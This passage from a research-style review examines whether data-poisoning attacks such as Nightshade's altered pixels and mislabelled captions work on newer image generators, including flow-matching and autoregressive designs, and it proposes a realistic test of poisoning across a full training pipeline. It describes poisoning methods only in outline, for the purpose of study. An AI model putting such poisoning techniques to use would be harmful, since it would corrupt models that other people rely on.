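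Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX use a newer design that combines a transformer with flow matching. Nightshade worked on Stable Diffusion 3.5 in Duan and colleagues' tests, and false captions worked on FLUX in Wu and colleagues' study of captioning programs, so the newer design doesn't make a generator immune to poisoning. These tests don't show whether it takes more or less poison to affect the newer models than older ones. Testing that would require giving both the same poison in updates of the same size.

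Autoregressive generators are further from the original experiments. They turn a picture into a sequence of tokens, $x_1, x_2, \dots$, and learn to predict each one from the caption and the tokens before it:

$$L = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, c)$$

Training an autoregressive generator on a cat picture captioned "dog" makes it more likely to produce cat tokens after that word, so mislabelled pictures should work in principle. Nightshade's altered pixels are less certain to work, because they have to make the program that turns images into tokens represent a dog as a cat. That program may differ greatly from the encoders on which the Chicago team tested its poison. *Token by Token, Compromised* covers backdoors in autoregressive generators, but no published test seems to have measured whether Nightshade causes ordinary swaps in them, such as cats for dogs.

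A generator's architecture may matter less than how the company prepares its data and trains the model. A company may update its generator with far more data than the experiments used, filter and recaption that data first, and apply preference tuning afterward. Researchers have tested several of these steps separately, but nobody seems to have published a test that puts poisoned data through all of them. An outside group could run such a test on a recent open model, using tens of millions of clean image-caption pairs and a realistic number of altered pictures, and count the wrong pictures the model produces before and after preference tuning.
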